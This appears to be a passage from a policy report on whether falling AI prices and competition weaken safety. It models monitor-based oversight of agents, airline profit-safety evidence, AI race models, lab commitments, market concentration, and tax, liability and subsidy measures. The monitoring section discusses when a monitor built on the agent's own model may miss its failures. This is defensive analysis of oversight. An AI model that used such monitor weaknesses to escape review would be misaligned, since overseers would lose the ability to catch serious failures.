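Monitoring and much of testing are inference, so a price cut lets a developer or customer buy more of both. In one common arrangement, a second model, which might cost a tenth as much to run as the agent, reads everything the agent does and flags anything suspicious for a person to review.

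Suppose one task in 1,000 goes seriously wrong, and the monitor flags 80% of those tasks and 0.4% of the others. As before, employees can check 5,000 tasks a day and recognize every serious failure they see.

| Tasks per day | Serious failures | Found by random checks | Tasks flagged by the monitor | Found by checking flagged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 5 | 480 | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 4,796 | 800 |
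| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 47,960 | 834 |

At a million tasks a day, the monitor raises the share of serious failures that employees find from 0.5% to 80%. At ten million, it flags almost ten times as many tasks as employees can check, so they find only 8% of the failures. Cheaper inference helps at that scale only if it is used to make the monitor more accurate, for example by having several models examine each flagged task.

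The assumed 80% detection rate matters a great deal. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may miss the same kinds of error the agent does, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that the detection rate in a developer's own tests will hold in use without evidence from real failures.

### Do thin profits reduce safety?

A safety program that costs 5% of revenue takes 10% of gross profit from a seller with a 50% gross margin, but 50% from a seller with a 10% margin. By lowering margins, price competition can therefore make the same program much harder to afford.

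Gross margin understates the pressure on sellers because it excludes research spending. Anthropic had a high gross margin in the third quarter of 2026 but still made an operating loss. Spending another 5% of revenue, or $850 million, would have more than doubled that loss.

A developer's size also matters, because testing a model costs about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a million. A $50 million annual testing program would take 5% of revenue for a developer with $1 billion in sales, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

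#### The airline evidence

Airlines offer a useful historical test because passengers can't easily judge how much an airline spends on maintenance and training. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accidents of 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with each airline's operating margin in the previous year, controlling for flight length, airline experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42.

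The 95% interval for that estimate just includes zero. The estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that good management explains both the profits and the safety.

The link between profit and safety seemed strongest among smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents among the largest. One explanation Rose offers is that the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airline safety, watched the largest more closely. Accident risk didn't rise after 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes but kept its safety rules.

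Madsen later studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found, according to Brigham Young University, that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target. Each 10% deviation from the target went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. If the same is true of AI, a developer that narrowly misses its investors' expectations may be more dangerous than one making huge losses.

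Passengers have reason to avoid careless airlines, because a crash kills an airline's own customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on people who never bought the product, or are hard to trace, which weakens the incentive to prevent them. AI developers also have no equivalent of the aviation regulator. Both differences suggest that thin profits could harm safety more in AI than Rose found they did among airlines.

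Even so, applying Rose's figure directly to AI would be a mistake. A 30-point fall in margin would imply a third more accidents, but a fall that large is about four times the typical variation in the airline data. The finding about small airlines is probably more useful, because it suggests watching small hosts that sell open-weight models near cost. These hosts have less money for monitoring and attract less scrutiny than OpenAI or Anthropic.

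### Why rich developers may cut corners too

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Profit margins play no part in the model. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with probability s. Enmity, e, measures how much each team would mind a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

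The calculation is simplest when the n teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own:

1. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ.
2. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so the gain is s × e ÷ μ per unit of safety given up.
3. The team wins with probability 1 ÷ n, so the cost of the extra risk is 1 ÷ n per unit.
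4. The two are equal when s = μ ÷ (e × n), and beyond that point no team gains from cutting further. If the formula gives more than 1, teams take every precaution.

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. The table gives it for μ = 1, along with the results when teams know their own capability or everyone's.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
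|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

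Prices enter this model indirectly. Cheap inference and open-weight models could let more teams compete, which raises n. Public benchmarks also show developers where their rivals stand, and Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge makes the race more dangerous. But the result doesn't depend on thin profits, because teams in the model cut safety to win the prize, however rich they are.

An experiment with people supports the idea that the state of the race affects safety choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more and moved a player forward faster, but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. All players risked only their own payoffs, so the experiment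 doesn't show how people would act if a failure hurt everyone.

Lower profits could even slow a race by making the lead less valuable. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulates three developers that divide their computing among research, safety and customers. Each gains by arriving first, but a catastrophe would destroy what all of them have. In the illustrative baseline, developers put half their computing into research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. When Gan halves the weight of the prize for arriving first, they cut research to 8% of their computing, and the risk falls to 49%.

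Price competition leaves developers less money for safety, but it also weakens one reason to hurry. This second effect is small if developers expect the winner to pull so far ahead that it escapes competition.

### What developers spend and how long they wait

Public evidence about safety spending is poor. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested from a rough count that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and called the investment a rounding error beside spending on more powerful models. But headcounts leave out computing used for automated tests, and they depend on which jobs count as safety work. Gan assumes that 5% of computing goes to safety, but this is a simulation input, not a measurement. A forecaster who needs a number should use a range and look for disclosures of computing used for testing.

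Since April 2026, OpenAI has released its flagships two to three months apart. That interval limits how much a developer can learn from one model's public use before releasing the next. Release dates are indirect evidence about testing. Developers can test one model while training another, so the interval doesn't show how long each test lasted.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training or delay releases when its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that holding back would help nobody if rivals kept going.

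Gan's simulation suggests that this argument is too strong. If one of the three developers almost stops its research, the others cut theirs from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that bound all three to the same slow pace would reduce that chance to 6%. A developer that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of that reduction but bears most of the commercial cost.

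Developers have shown more interest in slowing down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for "pacing the frontier," which means developing AI's abilities more slowly so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October share filing as a sign that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

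Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It calls for internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

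Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The minimum standards are due four months after the signing, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models within two months of it.

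The limited preview of GPT-5.6 and the restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos models show that developers can delay or restrict a valuable model, at least when they or the government see a specific danger.

### Would fewer sellers be safer?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) argues for fewer developers. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed, because each firm has more rivals to beat. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway.

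The number of competitors also determines whether richer firms are safer. Extra money lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few competitors, because firms spend enough of it on safety, but raises the risk when there are many. High profits are therefore reassuring only in a concentrated market. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda as favoring, in some circumstances, both fewer competitors and financial support for those that remain.

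Subsidies to AI developers have to be large to improve safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes the risk of disaster as low as desired, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner has room to be careful. A small subsidy can increase the danger by narrowing the gap between developers or speeding up the recipient. Subsidizing a developer only slightly more cautious than its rivals often increased the danger.

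The Civitas Institute takes the opposite view, arguing that protecting a group of incumbents, whether through mergers or regulation, produces a stagnant market that serves the public badly. It says competition can make AI safer if customers know the risks of each product, and that they are getting better information as researchers publish tests and laws such as California's SB 53 require developers to disclose safety information.

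Some theory supports this view for everyday errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells to competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot's mistakes hurt the reputation of the business using it, so competition generally pushes businesses to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The developer may spend too little because its customers get part of the benefit of its safety spending. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks.

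The disagreement therefore depends largely on who is harmed when something goes wrong. Customers can punish a seller for harm they notice, which favors competition. They can do little about harm to strangers or to everyone at once, so the argument for fewer developers is stronger in those cases.

Concentration can also make failures rarer but more widespread. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance a year of a serious failure that affects all its customers. If five independent developers share the market equally, there is about a 10% chance that at least one fails, but each failure reaches only a fifth of customers. With one developer, there is a 2% chance that every customer is affected. Better testing might halve that chance, but there would be no other developers to fall back on or to compare against, which could reveal mistakes.

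Five sellers provide less protection if their models share weaknesses. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that developers use similar methods and that many products rely on a few underlying models. In their analysis, greater similarity also makes a race to release early more likely. If all the models are safe or all are unsafe, a developer that releases first is less likely to be the only one with a safe product, so it gains more from the head start.

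Higher prices from concentration would give little extra time. In the earlier comparison between a market with two sellers and one with many, falling costs would cancel the price difference in less than four months. Most of the possible benefit would have to come from how the two sellers used their extra profit.

Developers could also cooperate without merging. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. But Gan notes that the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and suggests treating agreements about safety and research pace differently from agreements about prices or output.

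### Measures that act through price

Governments can change prices to slow deployment or pay for safety. The table applies four measures to the agent that handles a million tasks a day. Each task uses $0.80 of inference, a human review costs $5, and the monitor costs $0.08 per task and performs as before. Employees still have time for 5,000 reviews a day unless the rule requires more. A 1% rise in the cost per task reduces the number of tasks by 0.75%.

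| Measure | Tasks per day | Serious failures missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random checks | 1,000,000 | 995 |
| 20% tax on tokens | 876,000 | 871 |
| Employees must review 2% of tasks | 937,000 | 918 |
| Every seller must run the monitor | 933,000 | 187 |
| The government pays for the monitor | 1,000,000 | 200 |

The tax reduces failures only by reducing use, while the monitor catches most of them. If the monitor caught only 10% of serious failures, requiring it would leave 840 undetected, hardly better than the tax. The choice therefore depends on how well monitoring works in practice.

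#### Taxes on tokens and computing

A 20% token tax raises prices once. If prices fell 13-fold a year, they would cancel the increase in under a month, and at Zhu's rate in about four months. To slow adoption for longer, the government would have to keep raising the tax. The tax would also make automated monitoring more expensive unless the law exempted monitoring, and it would add only 3% to the cost of a task that an employee checks for $5.

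A tax on computing applies to research as well as use, but it doesn't always make AI safer. Jensen and colleagues found that higher computing prices improve safety only when developers would become less safe by expanding safety work and performance work in equal proportion. If safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing devoted to them, this condition holds when a 1% gain in performance reduces safety by more than 1%. Nobody has measured that figure for current models, so it is unknown whether higher computing prices would improve or reduce their safety.

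The same result applies to falling prices. If safety gets harder quickly as models improve, cheaper computing makes the race more dangerous, even if every developer spends the same share on safety.

#### Mandatory safety costs and liability

A safety rule that applies to every seller keeps careful sellers from losing customers to cheaper, careless ones. Tsoy found that minimum safety levels raise safety investment, but that strict ones lower profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Fixed requirements such as audits burden small developers most, so they also tend to concentrate the market.

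A rule that reserves computing for safety may do little to slow the race to build stronger models. In Gan's simulation, requiring every developer to devote 25% of its computing to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Developers respond by raising research from 50% to 75% of their computing, leaving none for customers. A real company needs revenue and wouldn't go that far, but the example shows that developers could meet a safety rule by serving fewer customers, which would raise inference prices without slowing research. Adding a common limit on research to the same safety requirement lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4%.

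Liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens. Choi and colleagues show that a single firm releases a model at the right time when two ratios match:

harm the firm doesn't pay for ÷ harm it pays for = customers' net benefit ÷ the firm's profit

Suppose a safe model would bring its developer $10 billion in profit and its customers $40 billion of value beyond what they pay, while a failure would do $100 billion of damage. Customers gain four times as much as the developer, so the right liability is $20 billion, which leaves others bearing four times as much of the damage as the developer. If competition cuts the profit to $5 billion and passes the other $5 billion to customers, the right liability falls to $10 billion. A fixed liability therefore becomes stricter as prices fall, and a single firm facing it would wait longer than it should to deploy.

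With two rivals, liability isn't enough, because each still gains from going first. Choi and colleagues conclude that direct regulation based on risk assessment may then be warranted. They cite Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who found that a tax on harm falls short when regulators don't know how risky developers believe their own models to be. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles instead propose two approvals, one for limited experiments and one for public release.

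#### Subsidized monitoring

Subsidizing monitoring and outside tests widens the safety margin without slowing AI use. The subsidy would help most where costs are rising and there are few private buyers, such as in independent testing of long agent runs.

Developers may use part of the added safety to go faster. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, developers raise their research spending and offset 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a similar result in a different model, where racing at full speed remains a stable outcome when the danger is low enough, even if safety research advances almost as fast as development can go.

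#### Limits on open weights

A ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models would give rules and institutions more time, because dangerous abilities would take longer to reach people whom no seller monitors. It couldn't recall weights already published. It would also weaken the main limit on closed models' prices, and higher prices would slow harmless uses along with harmful ones.

Such a ban would remove some outside checks, since any researcher can examine an open-weight model without its developer's permission. It also might not slow the race. In Gan's simulation, developers that publish every discovery immediately slow to the pace they would choose jointly, because none can get ahead. Actual releases, however, come late, leave out much of the research and also help foreign rivals.

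A narrower rule could delay the release of weights only for models in which testers find a specific dangerous ability. That would preserve most of the price competition, but its value would depend on testers finishing thorough tests before release, so rising evaluation costs would again be a problem.
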